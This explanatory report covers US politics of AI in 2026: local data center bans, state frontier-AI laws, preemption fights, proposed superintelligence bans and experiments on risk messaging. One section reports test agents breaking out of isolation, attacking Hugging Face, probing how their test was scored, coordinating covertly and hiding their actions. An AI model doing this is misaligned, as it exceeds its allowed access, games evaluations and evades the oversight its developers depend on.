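Texas had a shorter pause. Its grid operator had received requests to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the state's record peak, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all these data centers before any could move forward, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, their owners, and where they would get power and water. Abbott also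 ordered a pause in environmental permits. He lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium. By November 18, regulators were reviewing permits again, according to Rains's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (2026). The grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December.

In late March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause construction nationwide. Congress has not passed it.

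On November 3, voters sided against data centers on 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that affected them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Ohio cities such as Granville and Piqua that banned data centers outright, and others such as Defiance that banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the votes outside Ohio were advisory.

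Many of the Ohio bans won by large margins. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that several passed with more than 70% of the vote. Pro-industry groups spent millions of dollars on the midterm elections with little effect. The next governors of Georgia and Maine have also supported pauses.

### What opponents object to

Gallup first asked about data centers in March 2026. Its *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

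A data center cannot melt down, so people are not ranking data centers and nuclear plants by the worst accident each could cause. This is only weak evidence of stigma, because a nuclear plant supplies electricity and employs hundreds of people for decades, while a data center consumes electricity and creates few permanent jobs. People who expect nothing in return can reasonably refuse even a modest nuisance.

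In April Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words.

| Reason for opposing a local data center | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Heavy use of resources, including water (18%) and energy (18%) | 50% |
| Quality of life, such as traffic or loss of land | About 20% |
| Economic costs, such as higher utility bills | About 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |

Most of the remaining objections were about AI itself. Among people who wanted a data center nearby, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

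Evidence supports some of these complaints better than others. Platformer's columnist considers many claims about water overstated but accepts that data centers can raise electricity bills, cost governments tax revenue, emit greenhouse gases and disturb neighbors' sleep. Ruddock cites research that puts the projected cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers at nearly $3.3 billion. In support of the climate complaint, Common Dreams' *Pause Data Center Buildout* cites an estimate that about 37% of the gas-fired capacity proposed in the past two years is linked to data centers and AI.

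Andy Masley, a blogger who is worried about advanced AI, has spent more than a year rebutting exaggerated claims about AI's environmental effects. He describes an influential headline that led readers to think a data center's normal water use had dried up people's taps, when the story was about the center's construction. Masley thinks residents who knew all the drawbacks and benefits would usually accept a data center. That is harder to believe where the state has waived the center's taxes, since tax revenue is often the largest benefit a town can expect.

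### Anger at the buildings or at AI

Masley concludes from the polls that most opponents are angry about data centers, not AI. He also cites a poll by the climate news site Heatmap, which let people write as much as they liked about why they opposed data centers. Very few gave a reason related to the risks of advanced AI.

Other writers think people oppose data centers as a way of opposing AI and its owners. Brookings calls data centers a proxy for public feeling about AI and quotes a Vox headline, "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders suggest in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) that opposing a data center may feel like the only tangible way to object to AI. Platformer's columnist thinks a main anxiety behind the opposition is that AI will take people's jobs.

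Survey answers favor Masley's reading, but they may understate how much AI matters. Zoning boards decide on land, traffic and noise, so experienced opponents learn to argue in those terms. Gallup's question mentioned artificial intelligence, so the results do not show how people would feel about an equally large building with another purpose. Among Americans who do not worry about the environment, 52% opposed a local data center, compared with 78% of those who do. Much of the opposition in the first group must have another cause, which could be traffic or electricity bills as easily as AI.

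Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some communities now restrict data centers before any developer has shown interest. This looks like a reaction to bad experiences elsewhere. It can also be prudent, because if a town waits, its new rules may not apply to a project already under review, as happened with the most advanced projects in New York.

The two readings are compatible. Most opponents probably object to the building for the reasons they give, and a dislike of AI makes them quicker to believe claims that the building is harmful and less willing to see a benefit, as the affect heuristic predicts. An experiment could separate the effect of the AI label from objections to the building itself by describing the same building to different people as an AI data center, an ordinary data center or a factory with the same needs.

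### Where residents have a vote

People angry at AI and people angry at the data centers themselves both turn to local land-use politics, because it is open to anyone. A resident can speak at a planning meeting, collect signatures for a ballot measure or run for the county board. As Platformer puts it, people may get nothing from their member of Congress but can delay almost any construction in their own town.

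Local governments can refuse a data center only if state law gives them that power. In Texas, cities have more authority over land than counties do. Hood County twice rejected a moratorium in February after a state senator warned that the county lacked the authority, according to The Texas Tribune. Hill County passed the state's first moratorium in May and rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million. The top official of Angelina County told residents, "We have no authority to do a moratorium," according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt a moratorium in June.

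Developers can also overcome a refusal. Officials in Saline township, Michigan (population about 3,000), rejected a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and reached a settlement that let them build. Schneier and Sanders add that the Trump administration has signaled it may override state objections or use federal land.

Elections have made data centers an issue for governors as well as towns. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania used to celebrate data center investment. In August, facing a Republican opponent who wanted to halt construction, he signed an order with new requirements for developers on energy costs, the environment and consultation with residents (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor attacked his Democratic opponent for being too friendly to data centers. Both parties can use the issue because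 most Democrats and most Republicans oppose having a data center nearby.

### Training and serving

AI companies use data centers to train models and to run them. During training, tens of thousands of connected chips adjust a model's internal numbers, often for weeks or months. Other chips then run the finished model each time someone uses it, which is called serving or inference. The most serious fears about frontier AI concern what training produces, while most everyday uses depend on serving.

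Masley argues that local bans mainly affect data centers that run AI models for users, not those that train them. Companies train frontier models on perhaps a dozen campuses, and as far as he knows no ban has stopped one. A training site needs power and empty land but doesn't have to be near users, so companies can build it where there are few neighbors. A shortage of capacity to run models would make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary people while the most capable models kept improving. Masley adds that people would then have less experience of what the models can do, which could leave them less prepared to judge the risks.

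Masley also cites the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that companies would build none of the blocked data centers in other states, but Masley thinks they would build many of them there. Such estimates are rough, but Narayanan's would have to be about a hundred times too low for the delay to reach a month.

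An audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis also suggests a small effect. Its analysts checked each project in the areas covered by more than 300 local moratoria, where about 21 gigawatts were planned. They expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the moratoria did not cover the site, did not apply to the permit or came at the wrong time. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, and at that pace the delayed projects equal about three weeks of construction. The audit left out the pause in Texas.

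Data Center Watch counted 75 projects in a single quarter that local opposition blocked or delayed by any means, while SemiAnalysis's audit looked only at the effect of moratoria, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Schneier and Sanders observe that campaigns do best against speculative, early-stage proposals that might never have gone ahead, and worst against advanced, well-funded projects. Developers could not soon build anything close to the 474 gigawatts requested in Texas, which shows how many proposals are speculative.

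VandeHei and Allen report that AI executives privately fear that voters will turn against data centers, slowing construction and leaving companies without enough computing power to improve their models. Investors seemed less concerned, and Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026) describes a business that was still booming in August. A forecast for 2027 may also miss the effect of bans passed in late 2026, because those bans would mostly stop data centers due to open after that year. If Georgia and Texas followed New York, companies would have fewer places to build.

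Masley's distinction between training and serving is less clear than it was. In some newer training methods, a model generates huge numbers of answers, which is the same kind of work as serving, and learns from the ones that score well. Serving also brings in revenue that pays for training. A large national shortage of computing power could therefore slow frontier AI. But a company short of chips can choose which work to cut, and competition gives it a strong reason to protect training.

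The bans could make frontier AI harder to oversee. Most training now happens at a few enormous sites, which makes it easier to locate. Masley warns that pressure to spread computing across smaller buildings, or move it into space, would weaken that advantage.

### Do bans crowd out rules on models?

Masley also worries about how politicians might use data center bans, though he says he is unsure. He suspects voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher than one who wants strict rules to prevent AI catastrophes. A politician who has supported a moratorium can claim to have done something about AI, so a second bill to regulate frontier models may seem unnecessary.

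Schneier and Sanders disagree with Masley about the danger but reach a similar conclusion. They think the greatest risk from AI is the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies, and they dismiss much of the talk of catastrophe as marketing. They suspect that AI companies would rather argue about data center construction than about how their products should be used in schools, hospitals and offices. They think the companies can lose many local fights and still get the data centers that matter most to them.

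The 1963 nuclear test ban is a precedent. It removed the most visible part of the arms race and may have weakened the campaign against the rest. But the treaty stopped atmospheric tests by the countries that signed it, while a local moratorium leaves most data centers running or under construction, so protesters have less reason to stop campaigning.

Nobody has yet measured whether support for data center bans reduces support for rules on models. New York is a mild counterexample to Masley's fear. In December 2025, Hochul signed a law requiring safety plans from frontier AI developers, seven months before she paused data centers. Because she acted on models first, her record cannot show whether a politician who starts with data centers will go on to regulate models. The 2026 campaign promises fit that fear somewhat better, since several winning candidates called for pauses or an end to tax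 breaks, neither of which would regulate models.

### Leverage, a national pause and local harm

Supporters of the bans have three main replies.

A moratorium gives a community leverage. Residents who can stop a project can demand conditions, and the pause gives officials time to write them. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, describes moratoria this way in *Bans and Moratoriums*. So far the leverage has worked on matters that state and local governments already control. Pennsylvania's order covers energy and the environment, and Texas demanded facts about tax breaks, water and ownership. Neither state asked a developer how it tests its models. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that a pause helps only if governments use the time to build real oversight. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes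 a similar case from the left and calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut."

A national moratorium would largely answer the objection that companies can build elsewhere. Masley himself says he could be badly wrong if the local campaigns lead to a national pause with strict export controls. Without the controls, companies could send their chips abroad, and China could catch up. A halt on construction would also be easier to enforce than a limit on software, since a building that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. Atmospheric nuclear tests were easier to ban than underground ones for a similar reason. But a pause would slow frontier AI without stopping it, because companies would keep training in the data centers they already have and researchers would keep finding ways to get more from each chip. It would also have to pass in Congress, where local opponents have the least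 influence.

The third reply is that local harms justify the bans whatever their effect on AI. A family whose electricity bill has risen can object without any view on AI, and the bans' small effect on training doesn't weaken that complaint. This is the strongest defense of the movement. A ban is still broader than these problems require, because a state could make developers pay for new power lines, limit noise at the property line and end tax exemptions. Towns cannot do most of this alone, so a moratorium may be the best measure open to them until their state acts.

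A ban can also move the harm instead of removing it. The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* predicts that if one state refuses data centers, another will build them. The Purdue researchers Vasundhara Kaul and Daniel Schiff found that counties with larger non-white populations tend to have more data centers, even after accounting for population, available land, existing environmental conditions and state tax policy. Their study does not show why. In Grossmann (2026), *Data center expansion and the AI backlash*, Kaul and Schiff warn that powerful communities tend to pass harms on to those less able to object. Effective local opposition may push the next project, with its bills, noise and fumes, to a county less able to fight it in court.

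## Rules aimed at the most capable AI systems

Unlike bans on data centers, laws passed in California and New York regulate how companies train or test their AI models. Members of Congress and the head of an AI company have proposed stricter laws. In June 2026, a federal department also cut off access to two frontier models for 18 days.

### California and New York

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, the state's first attempt to regulate the most capable AI systems. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Supporters commissioned polls that showed large majorities in favor, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered large models even when people used them for routine tasks. He then asked a panel of experts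 for advice.

The panel's report shaped a milder law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They may not punish whistleblowers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks.

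California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists the abilities that concerned the state's lawmakers, including helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, conducting a cyberattack and evading the developer's control. But the law sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has complied.

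New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and they dropped the prohibition. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the change to pressure from the technology industry. The amendments also lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, according to the National Law Review. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

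Public feeling did little to shape either law. The earlier, stronger bill had failed despite favorable polls in 2024, and the contest over SB 53 was among organized groups. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and its supporters included labor unions, AI safety groups and the AI company Anthropic, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Two industry associations opposed it, and three more said they would unless lawmakers amended it.

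Industry money made it riskier for politicians to support popular AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president and others, first targeted Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored RAISE. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Such spending matters most when few people base their vote on an issue, and Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 midterm campaign.

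### The fight over state laws

Public feeling counted for more when Congress tried to limit states' power to regulate AI. On July 1, 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have used federal broadband money to press states not to regulate AI for ten years. Governors and attorneys general from both parties, child safety groups and musicians had campaigned against it. Most of them talked about children, fraud and imitated voices rather than frontier AI. The margin overstates senators' agreement, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose.

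The vote left the states free to act but created no rule, and the Trump administration soon looked for a way to limit state AI laws without the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds. Hochul signed RAISE eight days later. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

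The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. EPIC has a good case, since federal law displaces state law only through Congress or an agency Congress has authorized. But the pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued but before any judge ruled. EPIC says the new version drops many of the testing requirements.

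As of December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden them for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

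The FRONTIER Act would leave in place many of the everyday limits that voters ask for but restrict the kind of law that addresses frontier AI. Trahan has since moved away from this approach, calling on November 19 for a federal floor, under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Nobody has settled who would decide which law protects more. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the chances of her proposal.

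### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but hundreds broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorized and about 700 had joined the attack. Most appeared to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents also tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

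The break-in caused no known injuries, but it implied that a leading company could not contain its own systems. Kasperson and colleagues call this kind of implication signal value. The Three Mile Island accident was similar, and support for new reactors fell sharply within weeks.

Polls do not show a comparable drop for AI, mainly because they were not designed to detect one. Quinnipiac's September finding that most Americans worry about AI threatening human survival is a single reading taken after the event, so it cannot show a change. Such fear was also common long before. In May 2023, 61% told Reuters and Ipsos that AI threatened humanity's future. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work. In a survey of 2,000 Americans that it published in October 2025, 64% thought such systems should not be built until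 they are proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5% favored fast development with little regulation. The institute chose the wording, which may have affected the exact shares.

The effect on politicians is easier to see. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on September 3, Sanders cited the attack. Common Dreams describes the bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The abilities the bill treats as dangerous include conducting unauthorized cyberattacks, which the agents had just done.

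The break-in probably helped to bring the bills forward, but some would have appeared without it. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies eventually signed a July statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes his bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have a federal center track AI that helps build AI, as a direct response to that statement. AI models were also improving quickly that summer.

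On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court can order damages or changes at one company, and the threat of similar suits may make other companies more careful. SB 53 applies less clearly to the incident. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That clause might apply, because the agents hid their coordination.

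The incident did shift anger toward capabilities, mostly among people who write bills and bring lawsuits. Voters could decide on data centers in November, but they had no similar chance to vote on capabilities.

### Two bans and a speed limit

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the strictest proposal. The proposal would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and it would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a way of reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the summary compares to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could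 face the "corporate death penalty." The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence.

Polls suggest a large audience for a superintelligence ban, but Sanders had to encourage politicians to address it. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Congress has not passed the bill.

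A narrower ban would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit this until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary. Casar, the cosponsor of the broader bill, said in November that a ban on self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban is easier to defend than a ban on superintelligence because it leaves existing products on sale.

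Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five elements:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
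4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.
5. The government could slow the frontier more generally, including by blocking risky training.

Anthropic has adopted parts of this voluntarily. It reportedly delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). That is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require, which fits the argument that a company cannot slow down much unless its competitors do too.

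Public opinion influenced the plan less than it influenced the bans. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that began the campaign in September, gives faster progress since the summer as the first reason for slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably. Public hostility probably made it easier for them to do so, since a company risks less by asking for rules that most voters already want.

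### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, Axios reported. The worry is that costly audits and reviews would burden small competitors more than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In Europe, the cost of approving genetically modified crops burdened small companies more than large ones.

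Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different objection that is harder to answer. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous. But Anthropic is ahead in the race, is preparing to go public, and reportedly expects to tell investors about a market worth more than $30 trillion. Karpf thinks such a company should not decide how fast the industry moves, even if its concern is genuine.

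Trade associations for large AI companies fought SB 53 in California and helped weaken RAISE in New York, which counts against the simple view that frontier rules are regulatory capture that mainly protects those companies. The $500 million revenue test also puts the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Amodei's plan would let outsiders see what happens inside Anthropic and let officials stop its training runs, which an incumbent would not normally request.

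A limit on the speed of AI development is more suspect, because slowing every company can preserve the leader's position. Amodei also wants to keep export controls, which hold back Chinese competitors. These are reasons for Congress to write the thresholds itself rather than leave them to the companies, and to exempt firms far behind the frontier. They are not good reasons to reject outside testing, and Karpf's argument against self-regulation supports such testing.

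Mowshowitz (2026), a critic from the safety side, separately objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### The order against Anthropic's models

The strongest federal action against a frontier model came from the Commerce Department, an agency voters rarely notice. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) gives the terms and says the department lifted the controls on June 30. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July.

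Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it turned off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an interest in that claim, but the Congressional Research Service cites supporting evidence from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

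Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether the order made anyone safer. The harm is clearer, because people using the models for ordinary work lost access to them for 18 days.

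No public campaign had asked for the order, and the public may even have favored the company. In February, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during a dispute over military uses, the company's Claude app became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

The objections in Congress were about procedure. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, announced a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans asking about the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and review process. Kessler confirmed that no other agencies had conducted a review and said the law did not require one. He also told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the administration's voluntary program, under which developers can show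 the government a model up to 30 days before release. An order like this can take effect faster than legislation, but it applies to one company at a time, and a later administration could abandon the practice without a vote.

### Where to draw the line

According to Anthropic, the demonstration that preceded the order consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A defender does this to protect a system, but an attacker can use the same list of flaws to break in. Nuclear regulators have an easier task because a reactor and a bomb are different objects, and inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring it. The same AI model can write a school newsletter and find a security hole, so there is no separate dangerous object for the public to shun or the law to forbid.

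The measures therefore draw the line in different places.

| Measure | What brings a system under it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 10^26 operations in training, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Computing power and $500 million in revenue | Begins January 1, 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level ability across many tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | Not passed |
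| Human Control Over AI Act | Ability to improve itself | Not passed |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, tests and a much stronger model's role in building the next | Proposal |
| Commerce Department order | Two named models and the user's nationality | Lifted June 30 |

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, and a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. The European Union's AI Act also uses it, with a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. In the terms of the dispute over modified crops, this is a process-based rule, and it has the usual weakness of depending on how a product is made rather than what it can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation, so a new model below the threshold may be as dangerous as one above it was a year earlier. SB 53 also does not distinguish a huge model that forecasts weather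 well from one that designs viruses well.

A law like SB 53 only requires developers above its threshold to look for danger and report it, so a threshold that is too broad only creates some extra paperwork. A ban needs a much more exact threshold, because a developer on the wrong side of it could go to prison.

In November the libertarian magazine Reason objected that the superintelligence ban would criminalize today's AI, and the bill's wording gives that objection some force. The sponsors define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. They do not say whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. Frontier models already outperform most people at translation, examinations and many programming tasks. The bill would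 also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, some of which current agents may have.

Supporters could reply that the definition covers the newest systems on purpose, because they want to pause advanced development anyway. That argument works for models that companies have yet to train, but it is a poor defense of a definition that might also cover a chatbot people use for homework and recipes. Congress could narrow the definition by naming the abilities that matter, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help.

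Tests come closest to a product-based rule, because they measure what a model can do. But testers find only what they look for, a model may behave differently when it is not being tested, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Safeguards also complicate the results. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with protections against misuse and gave Mythos 5, a model of the same class, only to selected defenders of computer systems. Because access in that arrangement depends on the user, a rule would have to cover the safeguards and the customers as well as the model.

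Amodei's speed limit would not require regulators to define a dangerous trait, but they would still have to decide when one model is "much stronger" than another and when a model is helping to build its successor. AI already does some of the work of building new models, from writing code to running experiments. A ban on self-improvement would also require regulators to decide when a model is helping to build its successor, with criminal penalties attached.

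## What experiments show about messages on AI risk

Experimenters can test whether a particular warning changes people's minds by choosing at random who reads which message. Polls cannot isolate the effect of one warning, because respondents have usually already heard many. Experiments on AI messages have studied what alarms people and, to a lesser extent, what people then want governments to do.

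### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or come close). Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so typically saw each message about three times.

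Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children came second and were the most consistent, while those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth of six themes.

Each theme had so few messages that a single one could pull down its average. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of a line that began "AI was a good therapist." Without that line, the theme averaged about zero, meaning people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. The extinction theme might also have scored differently with three other sentences.

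The test measured which messages people preferred to others, although the researchers present it as a measure of which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Everyone read all the themes and there was no comparison group, so the results cannot show whether any message increased concern, let alone support for a particular law. Even the lowest-ranked message may persuade people. In the researchers' focus groups, participants worried about losing work but often thought it was up to them to retrain, which suggests that concern about jobs may not lead to support for a law.

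Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction performed poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing* describes the group's plan to compare how warnings about different harms affect people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition. In the resulting trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm came first with 100, while job losses scored 58 and harm to relationships 38. More than a quarter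 of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure alone does not show how many would have signed anyway.

The British trial and the American test found similar results for messages about extinction but not for messages about jobs. This may be because the studies took place in different countries and used different measures, since people can find a message about unemployment compelling without seeing anything to do about it. The American test also left out messages about the environment, the theme that did best in Britain and the one that local opponents of data centers raise most.

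Messages can change people's attitudes without leading more of them to act. In a trial on another subject, reported in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 3,493 British adults read either an unrelated text or one of five kinds of argument for protest rights. All five arguments made attitudes more favorable. Only the one with the smallest effect on attitudes, which gave examples of successful protests, led more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of Parliament. The increase was 2 percentage points.

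Messages about extinction may do badly because extinction is abstract, not because it is too large or too distant. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports.

A long argument can also shift the views of a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a lecture at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered questions both before and after, the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with the largest increases among newcomers to the subject. The study had no comparison group, and an audience whose average estimate starts at about 50% is far from typical.

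These tests all came before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and the AI executives' calls for a slowdown in September. Public opinion may have shifted since. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* that September, after a week of public warnings. Messages about losing control of AI might now sound less like science fiction.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

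Some critics of AI safety campaigns argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

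Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, present harms or benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

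Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the ratings for present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

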